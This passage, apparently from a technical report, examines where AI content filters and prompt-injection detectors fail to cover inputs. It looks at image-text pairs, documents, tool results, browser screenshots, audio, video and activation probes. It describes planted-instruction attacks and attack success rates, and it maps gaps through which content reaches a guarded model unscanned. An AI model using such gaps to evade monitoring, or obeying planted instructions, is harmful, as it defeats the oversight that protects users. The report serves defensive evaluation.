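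Training data probably explains part of the gap between text and images. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProGuard* that both the categories and the training examples of existing image-and-text filters lean towards text. They trained their own filter on about 87,000 examples, split roughly equally between texts, images and text-image pairs. For Shieldstral, Mistral had about 50 million text examples but only 4.5 million with images. Its researchers could have a language model rewrite safe text into harmful text, but they had no equally easy way to make harmful images, and public collections with images are smaller and cover fewer harms.

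Even a well-matched benchmark can misrepresent a deployed filter's performance, because F1 depends on how common harmful content is. A filter that catches 85% of harmful items and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones has an F1 of 85% on a test with equal numbers of each. If only 100 requests in a million are harmful, its F1 falls to about 0.1%, even though both rates are unchanged.

### Harm that depends on the image and text together

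Some text and images are harmless separately but harmful together. *ShieldVLM* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photo of chrysanthemums paired with the sentence "Let's bring these to the wedding." Bringing them would be deeply offensive in cultures that associate the flowers with mourning.

Separate text and image filters, however accurate, can't block a message that is offensive only because of its combination of text and image without also blocking inoffensive messages. For example, a photo of either chrysanthemums or roses could be paired with a sentence about either a wedding or a memorial, where only the chrysanthemums with the wedding sentence would cause offence. To stop that message, either the text filter must flag the wedding sentence, which also blocks it when paired with roses, or the image filter must flag the chrysanthemums, which also blocks them when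 paired with the memorial sentence. Changing the thresholds doesn't help, because neither filter receives both the text and the image.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts harmful text-image pairs into four types, according to whether the text and the image are each safe alone. Separate text and image filters may catch three of these types, but they miss pairs in which both parts are safe alone.

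Cui and colleagues collected 2,100 image-text pairs of this type and identified five ways the harm can arise. The context may change the meaning of an act, as when someone tells jokes at a funeral. The picture may change what a word refers to, as when "odd clothing" accompanies a photo of ethnic dress. Other pairs rely on a visual metaphor, an implied threat or, as with the chrysanthemums, cultural knowledge. Most of the models the team tested did best when the harm came from context and had more trouble with metaphor and cultural knowledge.

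A filter that reads both parts together could in principle catch such pairs, and OpenAI designed its moderation model to judge an image alone or with text. Cui and colleagues tested the model on 210 harmful posts, each pairing an image with text, and 210 harmless ones. The model classified 50.1% correctly, about what a filter would achieve by passing everything, and its F1 on the harmful posts was 0.7%. On a different set of posts, in which the harm was explicit, its F1 was 86.4%. The 2025 result is still relevant because OpenAI's reference page lists no newer snapshot of the model.

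The low score reflects both the limits of the filter's policy and a failure to connect image and text. Misinformation and violations of morality make up 600 of the collection's 2,100 pairs, and OpenAI's filter has no category for either. Many other pairs involve hate or insults, which the filter checks only in text. The filter would pass many of these pairs under its own policy even if it interpreted them correctly. The collection also includes a question that could misleadingly imply that penguins can fly, which few services would want to block.

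ShieldVLM, the filter that Cui and colleagues trained for this task, had an F1 of 88.1% on the same harmful posts. Its training examples came from the same collection as the test, which gave it an advantage. Reasoning about the image and text before giving a verdict raised its average accuracy on this test only from 84.2% to 85.0%, but raised its accuracy on explicit harm from other collections from 83.7% to 89.2%. Cui and colleagues suspected that the version without reasoning had learned superficial patterns in their collection, so the 88.1% may overstate how well such a filter would do on ordinary posts.

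How training examples are labelled also matters. For some of Shieldstral's training data, Calvi and colleagues labelled a pair unsafe if either the image or the text was unsafe. Under that rule, the chrysanthemums at the wedding would count as safe. A filter that learned only from such labels would have the same weakness as two separate filters, even though it received the image and text together.

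The same problem can arise within a single picture or across several. Whether a meme is hateful often depends on how its words relate to its image, and in the SingGuard tests no model had an F1 above 87% on hateful memes. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested filters on sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful as a group. OpenAI's moderation model caught 16.4% of the harmful sets and Llama Guard 4 caught 9.4%.

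General-purpose models did much better on those sets. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 71.4%, but it wrongly flagged 9.8% of the harmless sets, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's filter. If nearly all the images a service receives are harmless, switching from OpenAI's filter to Gemini would catch about four times as many of the harmful sets but produce almost three times as many false alarms.

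## Coverage of documents, retrieved pages and tool results

A document can contain several types of input. The manufacturer's safety sheet in the gardener's request may include typed paragraphs, a scanned page with a signature, a photo of the bottle, a table of doses, a reviewer's comment, and metadata such as the author's name. A filter can accept the file but examine only some of these parts, while the model it guards reads parts the filter did not examine.

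### What the filter and the guarded model each get from a file

A text extractor copies the characters stored in a file, so it handles typed paragraphs well. It usually keeps the words of a table but may lose the rows and columns, which can separate a dose from the product it belongs to. It gets no text from a scanned page unless the scanner's software added a layer of recognised text. Extractors differ in whether they include comments and metadata, which are stored separately from the main text.

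The guarded model often gets more than a document's extracted text. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, as of November 8, 2026, Claude receives an image of every page of a PDF along with the page's text. OpenAI's *File inputs*, from the same month, describes the same treatment of PDFs for models that can read images. For Word and PowerPoint files, OpenAI's models get only the text.

Model Armor, Google Cloud's filter for AI applications, extracts text from PDFs, plain text files and Microsoft Office files. As of October 26, 2026, it did not screen images inside any of them, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*.

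| Part of the file | Claude (PDF) | OpenAI models (PDF) | OpenAI models (Word) | Model Armor (PDF or Word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Text and page image | Text and page image | Text | Text |
| Scanned page without a text layer | Page image | Page image | Nothing | Nothing |
| Photo or chart | Page image | Page image | Nothing | Nothing |
| Comments and metadata | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

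If Model Armor is the only input filter, a scanned safety sheet in a PDF is a coverage gap for both companies' models, because they can read the scan but the filter doesn't check it. The same scan pasted into a Word file creates no gap with OpenAI's models, because neither the model nor the filter processes it. OpenAI advises developers who need the charts in a Word file to convert it to PDF first. This can improve answers, but it also gives the model images that the filter doesn't check.

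With spreadsheets, the filter may read more than the model. OpenAI's system parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model. A filter that extracts the whole file could therefore block a request because of something in row 1,500, which the model might never read. However, a model with a tool for running code can open the remaining rows, which then reach it as tool results and may need a separate check. OpenAI said in June 2026 that ChatGPT Enterprise always uses such a tool for spreadsheets.

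The Model Armor filter also has a lower size limit than some models: it accepts documents of up to 4 MB, while OpenAI accepts files of up to 50 MB and Anthropic accepts requests of up to 128 MB and 600 pages. Either company's models could take a 20 MB PDF whole, but the developer would have to split it for the filter.

A developer can find these gaps with the same blocked-word test as for Bedrock, putting a different invented word in each part of the file. If the guarded model can repeat a word that the filter didn't report, the filter doesn't cover that part of the file.

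### Why harmful topics and planted instructions need separate checks

Microsoft gives an example of prompt injection in which a document contains an instruction to announce on the company's blog that its security has been breached. A filter for harmful topics would find nothing to flag, because the instruction would be an ordinary request if the blog's owner had typed it. It is an attack because an outsider wrote it and the user never asked for it, so a classifier needs information about the text's source as well as its wording.

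Language models process all their inputs as one stream of text, and Microsoft reports that they can't reliably distinguish a user's commands from outside data in that stream.

A prompt injection detector has the opposite limitation. It will probably pass a news article that describes a killing in detail, even in an app for children, because the article contains no instructions. Some content sets off both kinds of filter. In a sample result in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* (May 2026), Model Armor flags one prompt separately for dangerous content and for prompt injection. OpenAI's moderation model has no category for prompt injection, so a web page that scores 0 in all thirteen categories could still contain planted instructions.

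Ordinary documents can also cause false positives. The gardener's safety sheet is full of commands, such as "Rinse the container three times", that the manufacturer wrote for people. A prompt injection detector has to distinguish instructions meant for the reader from those meant for the model. Google Cloud suggests starting with a medium threshold for prompt injection, but a high one for applications like Gemini Enterprise, its AI assistant for workplaces, to avoid false positives. At the high setting, Model Armor flags only content that it rates as almost certainly a prompt injection. Gemini Enterprise is the only Google product whose built-in connection to Model Armor scans documents, so under this advice those scans use the least sensitive setting.

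### Prompt Shields and documents as strings of text

Prompt Shields, Microsoft's detector for attempts to manipulate a model, distinguishes attacks by the user from attacks by a third party who plants instructions in a document or an email (Microsoft, *Prompt Shields*, May 2026). The developer submits the user's prompt and the documents separately, which identifies the outside text for the service.

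A "document" in Prompt Shields is a string of text that the developer supplies. The text can come from a retrieved document, a tool's output or other material for the model, according to *Azure Prompt Shields*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation. To check a PDF, the developer must first extract its text, and Prompt Shields does not inspect anything the extractor leaves out.

The service also limits how much text it accepts. In documentation from about 2024, Microsoft allowed up to five documents per request, totaling up to 10,000 characters. TrueFoundry, which makes an AI gateway, still listed a limit of 10,000 characters per request in August 2026. A 400-word page has about 2,400 characters, so one request holds about four pages.

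A sixteen-page safety sheet has about 38,400 characters and needs four requests. If the developer cuts it into separate pieces, a cut could split a planted instruction in two. Overlapping the pieces by 500 characters keeps any shorter instruction whole in at least one of them. Four overlapping pieces cover

10,000 + 3 × 9,500 = 38,500 characters,

so in this case the overlap requires no extra requests.

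A filter can be less accurate in some languages, even when the text fits within its input limit. Microsoft trained and tested Prompt Shields on eight languages, including English, Chinese and German, and warns that quality may vary in others. Prompt Shields could still check a safety sheet in Polish, which is not one of the eight, but its verdict might be less reliable.

Developers can also use Prompt Shields inside Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, by tagging the document text in a prompt. In documentation from May 2026, Microsoft offers two checks on tagged text, one for planted instructions and one for whether the documents support the model's answer. It applies the checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm to the latest user message. One example puts the tagged document in the system prompt. Read literally, the documentation means Foundry would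 not check that document for violence, although it would check the same text in the user's message.

Foundry has another defence, called spotlighting, which re-encodes document text so that the model can recognise it as less trustworthy than the user's instructions. In Microsoft's experiments with GPT models, spotlighting techniques reduced the success rate of planted instructions from over 50% to below 2%. Because spotlighting doesn't try to detect attacks, it can help against an instruction that a classifier misses, but only in text that the application has identified as a document. It lengthens the text, so a large document may no longer fit in the request. As of June 2026, spotlighting was off by default and did not work with Foundry's agents.

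### How Model Armor's coverage depends on the route

Model Armor accepts whole files as documents, but only through some routes. A developer can call the filter directly or use one of Google's integrations, which connect it to another product. Google Cloud listed this coverage as of August 31, 2026:

| Route to Model Armor | Text | Documents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct interface | Yes | Yes | Yes |
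| Gemini Enterprise | Yes | Yes, except images inside them | No |
| Apigee, Agent Gateway, Service Extensions, Google's tool servers, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Yes | No | No |

If a company moved its application from the direct interface to Apigee, Google's gateway for traffic between programs, it would lose document and image checks even if it kept the same filter and thresholds. But the direct interface takes more work because it only reports what it finds, and the developer has to write the code that blocks the request, whereas the integrations can block requests themselves.

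The routes also differ in which steps of a task they check. Apigee and Gemini Enterprise send Model Armor the user's prompt, the final answer, and retrieved material such as web search results. With the direct interface, the developer decides what to send. Google Cloud tells developers of chat applications to submit only the latest user message as the prompt, without the conversation history or the system prompt. A developer who does only this won't send the filter any web search results, which Apigee would check. The direct interface can, however, check PDFs that Apigee can't.

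Image screening, which Google added to Model Armor in June 2026, has further limits. It is available only in Model Armor's US and EU multi-regions and accepts one JPEG, PNG or BMP image of up to 4 MB per request. A request can't contain both text and an image, so the gardener's question and photo need separate requests. Model Armor also keeps no conversation history, so it can't detect harm that arises only from the combination of a picture and its caption.

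If a developer sends an image to a location without image screening, a field in the response indicates a failure. An application needs to check this field before it treats a response with no findings as clean.

### LiteLLM and attachments it can't scan

LiteLLM is a gateway that can run Model Armor on requests to many companies' models. Since version 1.92.0, it has scanned documents that an application includes directly in a request, according to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* (as of November 28, 2026). The gateway decodes each attachment, identifies its file type and sends it to Model Armor before the request reaches the guarded model. If Model Armor flags any document, the gateway blocks the whole request.

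What happens to other attachments depends on their type and on two settings. One setting allows files that the request links to or identifies by ID but doesn't include. The other allows requests through when a scan fails.

| Attachment | Default | Unscanned references allowed | Failed scans allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported document up to 4 MB | Scans it | Scans it | Scans it |
| Image | Lets it through unscanned | Lets it through unscanned | Lets it through unscanned |
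| File ID or link | Blocks the request | Lets it through unscanned | Lets it through unscanned |
| Document over 4 MB | Blocks the request | Blocks the request | Lets it through unscanned |

By default, LiteLLM blocks documents that it cannot screen but lets images through unscreened. Its documentation attributes the image gap to the Model Armor interface that LiteLLM uses for files, although Google's direct interface offers image screening.

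LiteLLM's default for file IDs can conflict with ordinary use. Anthropic suggests uploading large PDFs once and then referring to them by ID, which keeps requests small. LiteLLM then receives only the ID, so it has no content to scan and blocks the request. If a developer changes the setting to get the application working, those files go unscanned. It would be safer to scan each file at upload and then accept only the IDs of files that passed.

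LiteLLM also has a mode that records findings without blocking anything, which developers can use to try out a filter. This mode doesn't scan attached documents or the arguments a model writes for its tools, so a trial would show no findings in PDFs, whatever they contained.

### Tool descriptions, arguments and results

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as web search or email. Much of what it reads comes from those tools rather than the user. If the gardener asks an agent to look up the local rules on pesticides near wells and email them to her neighbour, the agent reads each tool's name, description and schema (the list of fields the tool accepts). It then writes arguments, such as search terms, and receives results, such as web pages.

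When a developer requests moderation scores along with an answer, OpenAI's filter checks the tool-call arguments and results that appear in the conversation, but not tool names, descriptions or schemas. This makes little difference if the developer wrote them. But many agents use other companies' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. The tool's supplier then writes the description, so the model reads third-party text that the filter doesn't check. In Converse requests, Bedrock's guardrails skip tool-call arguments and results as well as tool names, descriptions and schemas.

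Foundry can check an agent's traffic at four points: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. As of June 2026, Microsoft offered the two tool checks as a preview, and only for agents built with its Foundry Agent Service. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks for violence only in the user's input and the final output, so violent text can pass between the agent and its tools unchecked.

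The tool checks have no effect with a tool that doesn't support them, even if the developer has turned them on. In an April 2026 version of its documentation, Microsoft listed eight supported tools, including Azure AI Search, Bing Grounding and Browser Automation.

LiteLLM can send the results of MCP tools to Model Armor if the developer adds a setting. It sends only the text, so images, audio and embedded files in the results pass through unscanned. For example, the filter can check a web page that a tool returns as text, but not a screenshot of the same page.

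### Screenshots and Anthropic's browser agent

Screenshots matter most for agents that operate a web browser. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, takes screenshots of the tabs it works in to see each page and decide what to do next. Anthropic says it scans all untrusted content that enters the model's context (everything the model can read at that point). It says its classifiers detect attacks in forms including hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements such as buttons. This claim is broader than any made for the gateways above, but it applies to Anthropic's browser agent, not to every application built on Claude.

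Anthropic tested the agent with an automated attacker that combined many known techniques and adapted its attempts. 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 when it had only its training to protect it. Anthropic's original safeguards lowered this to 7.6% and its improved safeguards to 1.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the three figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The improved safeguards included better classifiers and a better way of steering the model after a detection, and Anthropic didn't measure the two separately. It also gave no results by input type, so the test doesn't show how well the classifiers detect instructions in images.

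These percentages count individual attacks, and an attacker may be able to try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ = 76%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly a small risk adds up.

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that by November 2026 the success rate in internal testing was below 0.08%. At 0.08%, the same calculation gives about 8%. The newer figure is for Claude Opus 4.8, and both the model and the safeguards had changed since the earlier test, so the improvement can't be attributed to the classifiers alone.

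The current version also has a classifier that checks every action before Claude carries it out. If this classifier flags a risk, the system blocks the action or pauses for the user's approval. Suppose the classifier for incoming content misses an instruction, hidden in a web page, to email the gardener's address to a stranger. The action classifier could still stop the email, whether the instruction arrived as text or in a screenshot. It offers less protection if the hidden instruction only changes Claude's answer, for example by making Claude tell the gardener that the pesticide is safe to use beside a well.

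## Coverage of audio and video

The filters that OpenAI and LiteLLM document for live speech check a transcript rather than the audio. OpenAI's moderation model does not classify audio, so a developer must transcribe a phone call before using the model on it. The model that the filter protects may process the audio directly and pick up information that is missing from the transcript.

### Filtering a transcript of live speech

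Suppose the gardener phones a voice assistant and asks her question aloud. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails*, which is undated, describes how its gateway checks each turn of a call that uses OpenAI's interface for live conversation:

1. The gateway passes the sound to OpenAI unchanged.
2. OpenAI's software detects that the gardener has stopped speaking and transcribes what she said.
3. The gateway runs a filter on the transcript.
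4. If the filter finds nothing, the gateway tells the model to answer. Otherwise it cancels any answer in progress and has the assistant's voice read out a warning.

OpenAI's interface normally starts answering automatically, so the gateway turns this off when the call begins. Only LiteLLM's own content filter works in this mode. If a developer selects a different filter, such as Model Armor, the gateway logs an error but still starts, and calls go unfiltered.

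OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* (April 2026 version) describes a looser default, in which transcription runs alongside the model, so the transcript of the gardener's question can arrive after the model has begun to answer. To check the question first, a developer has to turn off automatic answers and trigger each answer after the check.

The guide's ready-made checks cover only what the assistant says. They run on the transcript of the answer every 100 characters, or about seven seconds of speech at 150 words a minute, and again at the end. The model usually produces text faster than the voice speaks it, so a check can often stop an answer before the caller hears the harmful part. Developers can also choose to check only the finished transcript, but the caller may already have heard the harmful part of a long answer by then.

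Transcription adds delay, and reducing the delay can add errors. According to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference page, developers can choose among five settings for how long one transcription model waits before producing text, and longer waits can improve accuracy.

If a word is misheard, a filter that checks a transcript of the user's speech can assess a different question from the one the model answers. OpenAI calls this transcript "a rough guide" because it may not match how the model interpreted the audio. For example, if a gardener says "fifty millilitres" and the model interprets this correctly but the transcript says "fifteen", the filter checks the wrong dose.

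OpenAI also has its own safeguards on live calls. Technology Magazine's *OpenAI Expands into Next-Gen Audio AI With Three New Models* reports that active classifiers can halt sessions that break the company's content guidelines, but does not specify whether they examine the sound or a transcript.

### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript may record only the words. Suppose a caller holding the pesticide bottle asks, "Is it safe to drink?"

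| Missing from a plain transcript | What it could reveal on this call |
|---|---|
| Tone | Panic, which suggests that someone has already drunk some |
| The speaker's apparent age | A small child is asking |
| Background sound | Someone is choking nearby |
| Overlapping voices | A second person is telling the caller what to say |

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that transcription discards hostile tone, urgency and background sound, all of which can matter for safety. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) makes a similar case for filters that process audio directly. Some transcription software can label speakers or note sounds such as laughter, which recovers some of the lost information.

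The missing cues matter more for some harms than for others. A request for help with a weapon is usually harmful because of its words, while recognizing a threat or an emergency may depend on hearing how someone speaks. The cues can also mislead a filter, which could mistake an adult who sounds young for a child or flag an agitated caller who is only in a hurry.

### Video as frames and a soundtrack

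A video is a series of still pictures, or frames, usually with a soundtrack. Filters commonly examine a sample of the frames, and a filter without audio support does not check the soundtrack. For example, a one-minute video at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, and a filter that samples one frame a second examines 60 of them, or 3.3%.

That percentage makes the loss look worse than it is, because neighbouring frames are usually almost identical. A more useful figure is the chance that at least one sampled frame shows a brief event. If the event starts at a random moment and the samples are evenly spaced, then

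chance = length of event ÷ time between sampled frames,

up to a maximum of 100%.

| Sampling | Time between frames | 0.2-second event | 1-second event | 10-second event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame a second | 1 second | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 128 frames from a ten-minute video | 4.7 seconds | 4% | 21% | 100% |
| 16 frames from a ten-minute video | 37.5 seconds | 0.5% | 3% | 27% |

Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained their filter on one frame a second, up to 128 frames, which is enough for a video of 2 minutes and 8 seconds. For a longer video, a filter with this limit must either space the frames further apart or leave out part of the video. For comparison, the team also tested image-only filters on 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, and counted a video as flagged if the filter flagged any of its frames.

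Sampled frames may also have low resolution. In training, the team limited each video frame to 50,176 pixels (224 by 224 for a square frame), which is probably too few to read the fine print on a pesticide bottle. A still image could have 32 times as many pixels.

When a filter checks video input, the frames it skips are a coverage gap only if the model it protects reads them. If the model and the filter both sample one frame a second at the same moments, neither receives the frames in between. Any frame that a video generator's output filter skips is a gap, because a person will see it.

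A filter that judges each frame separately loses the order of events, so it can't tell whether someone is putting pesticide into a locked cupboard or taking it out. Even so, 16 separate frames are often enough to recognise violence. With this method, GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier filter for text and images, had an F1 of 86% on XD-Violence, a collection of violent and ordinary videos.

### Guard models that take sound and video directly

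OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni accept text, images, audio and video. Academic research teams built both from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba that accepts the same four input types. Each comes in 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions.

In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained their filter on more than 210,000 labelled samples. Larger models wrote an explanation for each label, and the filter learned to produce a verdict, the categories violated and an explanation. The sources they list include about 149,000 text samples, 60,000 videos and 24,000 audio clips. Software produced 10,000 of the audio clips by reading text prompts aloud.

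GuardReasoner-Omni was trained on 181,000 samples in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate reasoning written by larger models. In the second, it was trained on cases it got right only some of the time, with a reward for correct verdicts that was reduced if a fully correct answer was too long. The second stage cut the average output from about 280 tokens to 177 and slightly improved accuracy.

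| Average F1, 7-billion-parameter versions | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni (requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 77% | 82% |
| Images | 75% | 92% |
| Video | 81% | 81% |
| Audio | 66% | 86% |

OmniGuard appears to do worse on audio than on text, and GuardReasoner-Omni appears to do better, but their tests differed. OmniGuard's audio average combines 88% on text prompts read aloud by software with 44% on MuTox, a collection of recorded speech labelled for toxicity. GuardReasoner-Omni scored at least 98% on three of its five audio sets and 80% on a fourth, but only 45% on MuTox, even though it had trained on MuTox data. Toxic clips are probably a minority of MuTox, which lowers F1, but the MuTox scores still give little reason to trust either filter with real conversations.

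Video scores vary as widely. GuardReasoner-Omni had an F1 of 96% on XD-Violence but 58% on SafeSora, which pairs written requests with AI-generated videos, even though it had trained on data from both. On two video collections that are not among its listed training sources, GuardReasoner-Omni, which was designed to handle video, usually beat GuardReasoner-VL, which judged 16 separate frames. The larger version of GuardReasoner-Omni won by 6 and 12 points, while the smaller version won by 10 points on one collection and lost by 1 on the other.

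The GuardReasoner-Omni tests of harmful answers include text, images and audio but no video. The model's video scores come from judging requests, so they are weak evidence of how well it would filter a video generator's output.

### The same sentences, written and spoken

FutureAGI's Protect accepts text, images and audio but not video. It is based on Gemma 3n, a small Google model that accepts raw audio. Avinash and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each of four harms, using about 93,000 samples in total.

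The team found few public recordings with safety labels, so they used software to read their text samples aloud. They varied the accent, emotion and speed, and added noises such as traffic and café chatter to some clips. The audio and text tests therefore contain almost the same sentences, which makes their scores easier to compare than most. The figures below are F1 scores for detecting violations, using the version of each add-on that the team chose to compare with other filters.

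| Harm | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 83% | 89% | 77% |
| Sexism | 95% | 87% | 91% |
| Privacy violations | 75% | 74% | 51% |
| Prompt injection | 97% | Not tested | 95% |

The filter scores lower on audio than on text, with drops ranging from about 2 points for prompt injection to 24 for privacy. Privacy may be harder because the filter has to catch names and numbers exactly, while a toxic sentence can still be recognised as toxic with a word missing. A version of the privacy add-on that gave a verdict without an explanation did better on audio, at 60%.

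Results from a newer filter suggest that this loss is avoidable. PerceptGuard, which also builds on Qwen2.5-Omni, scored 90% on both Aegis 2.0, a collection of written requests, and NVIDIA's Nemotron audio collection. Each collection has 1,928 requests, and the second appears to be a spoken version of the first. The larger GuardReasoner-Omni scored 87% on the written collection and 80% on the audio one.

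However, speech made from text can't show whether a filter makes good use of tone. Avinash and colleagues copied each clip's label from the written sentence, so an angry reading and a calm one have the same label. They varied the delivery to make the filter rely on meaning. That should help it handle accents and noise, but it also trains the filter to ignore the emotional cues that the team criticises transcripts for losing.

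The papers on OmniGuard, GuardReasoner-Omni and Protect also don't compare their filters with a good transcriber and text filter on the same recordings. They show that direct audio filters can work, but not that these filters catch more harm than the simpler method.

### What happens when a filter gets only part of the request

In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested filters on 11,024 harmful requests to AI systems that generate video with sound. Each request combines two or more input types from text, images, audio and video, and together the requests cover every such combination. Each filter received only the types it supports, with no transcripts or captions to replace the others. If a filter supported none of the types in a request, it skipped the request, which counted as a miss.

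| Filter | Input types it received | Requests skipped | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | Text | 4,325 | 32.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 4,325 | 35.5% |
| Shieldstral | Text, images | 1,300 | 40.1% |
| SingGuard | Text, images | 1,300 | 59.6% |
| SafeWatch | Video and accompanying text | 5,524 | 9.7% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni (3 billion parameters) | All four | 0 | 71.5% |
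| PerceptGuard | All four | 0 | 86.1% |

Qwen3Guard's score has two parts. It could attempt 6,699 of the 11,024 requests, or 60.8%, and it caught 58.5% of those:

0.608 × 0.585 = 35.5%.

On the same 6,699 requests, GuardReasoner-Omni caught about 68%. Its lead was therefore about 9 points on requests with text, compared with 36 points on the whole benchmark. About 84% of the roughly 4,000 additional requests it caught contained no text, so most of the difference came from covering more types of input rather than from judging the same material better.

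The text filters in the benchmark received only the typed part of each request, without transcripts of the audio. Their low scores therefore apply to a service that does the same and leaves the rest unchecked, and they don't measure how well transcript filtering works. Transcripts would probably have helped, because much of the benchmark's audio is synthetic speech made from written descriptions.

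Accepting every input type did not make a filter reliable. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 74% of requests with two input types but about 61% of those with four. It caught 86% of openly harmful requests and about half of disguised ones. SafeWatch caught fewer than 20% of the requests it attempted.

PerceptGuard did best, but Jiang and colleagues built it and trained it to recognise the types of disguise in their benchmark. A version trained only on safety labels caught 71.4%, almost the same as GuardReasoner-Omni. An independent test would show how much of the improvement carries over to other attacks.

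The team also tested for false positives on 550 harmless requests with two or three input types. GuardReasoner-Omni wrongly flagged 24.0% of them, and PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 8.5%. If most traffic is harmless, either rate would be hard to accept in a filter that blocks requests automatically.

### Cost, delay and what services can use today

Transcribing a single call is fairly cheap. OpenAI's live transcription model costs $0.017 a minute, according to The Decoder, so a ten-minute call costs 17 cents. A million such calls would cost $170,000, excluding any charge for the text filter. If the service already transcribes calls for its records, the filter can use those transcripts at no extra transcription cost. A direct filter avoids the transcription charge but needs its own computing power.

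A direct filter can also be fast. Protect took a median of 65 milliseconds to reach a verdict on text and 105 on audio, although the slowest 5% of audio clips took more than 321. Its explanation takes longer, but the service can act on the verdict before the explanation is ready. A filter that reasons in writing first is slower. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, GuardReasoner-Omni's 177 tokens would take about 1.8 seconds, a noticeable pause on a phone call. PerceptGuard was trained on written explanations but can give a verdict without writing one.

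The shortage of labelled recordings matters less when the harm is in the words. OmniGuard's average F1 on audio was 65.1% when Zhu, Wen and colleagues left audio out of its training, compared with 64.6% when they included it. The filter seems to have applied what it learned from text to speech. Written examples don't contain tone or background sound, so to detect harm in these, a filter needs real recordings with labels that take the sound into account.

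Companies can already build a filter that accepts text, images, video and audio. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation*, as of August 2026, explains how to do this with Gemini and recommends a small, cheap version of the model. The developer has to write the instructions, connect the filter and measure its accuracy. Google's sample instructions tell the model to answer "safe" when it is unsure, which reduces false positives but lets more doubtful content through.

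Such a filter is most useful when the model it guards accepts images as well as audio. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts text, images, audio and video in live conversations. If the gardener points her camera at the bottle and asks "Is this safe?", a filter that checks only the transcript receives her question, which is harmless on its own, without the image.

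OmniGuard, GuardReasoner-Omni and PerceptGuard are research models, and their papers report results from benchmarks, not live services. FutureAGI designed Protect for business use and describes how it would run in production, but has released only the text versions for download. The transcript checks from OpenAI and LiteLLM are documented product features, though neither company's guide gives a miss rate for speech.

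Most voice services should start by checking a transcript before the model answers, with an output filter to catch what that check misses. A direct audio filter is worth testing where the sound itself may indicate danger, such as on a crisis line or in an app for children. The service should first run it on its own recordings without blocking anyone, and count how many harmful calls it catches that the transcript filter misses.

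## Filters that read the guarded model's internal activations

A language model represents each token of its input as a list of numbers and passes that list through dozens of layers, each of which changes the numbers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Unlike the weights, they depend on the input. The model normally uses them to produce its next token and then discards them. An activation probe also reads them and estimates whether the exchange is harmful.

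An external filter such as Llama Guard 4 has to process the content from scratch, while a probe reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two open Google models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as a separate filter needs about 8 billion per token, or 21,000 times as many.

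Running a probe requires access to the model's internals. Anthropic can run one on Claude, and a developer can run one on a downloaded model, but a developer who only sends requests to Claude over the internet can't.

### How a linear probe calculates a score

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), then turns z into a score between 0 and 1. Because a single token can score high by accident, Cunningham and colleagues average z over a sliding window of the latest M tokens before applying the sigmoid:

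pₜ = σ((zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … ) ÷ M), with M values of z in the sum.

They used a window of 16 tokens in training. A real probe reads thousands of activations per layer, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the activations at one token are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and b is −0.5. Then

z = (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) + (−2 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 1.0,

and σ(1.0) = 0.73. With a threshold of 0.6, this token alone would trigger the filter. But suppose the window covers three tokens and the previous two had z values of −2.5 and −1.5. The average is −1.0, the score is 0.27, and nothing happens. If the next two tokens have values of 1.6 and 1.9, the average of the latest three rises to 1.5 and the score to 0.82, which triggers the filter.

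Once deployed, the probe instead uses a moving average that blends each new value into a running figure, so it only has to store one number between tokens rather than the last 16 values.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the harm may begin late. Suppose two exchanges open with the same question about how pesticides work, and only one goes on to ask about hurting a neighbour. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, even though it is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to e raised to the power of the averaged z. If the average in a harmful exchange is −2 at an early token and 3 at a later one, the later token gets 99.3% of the two tokens' combined weight, so the probe is barely penalised for rating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule gives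 the most weight to tokens with high scores, which discourages false positives.
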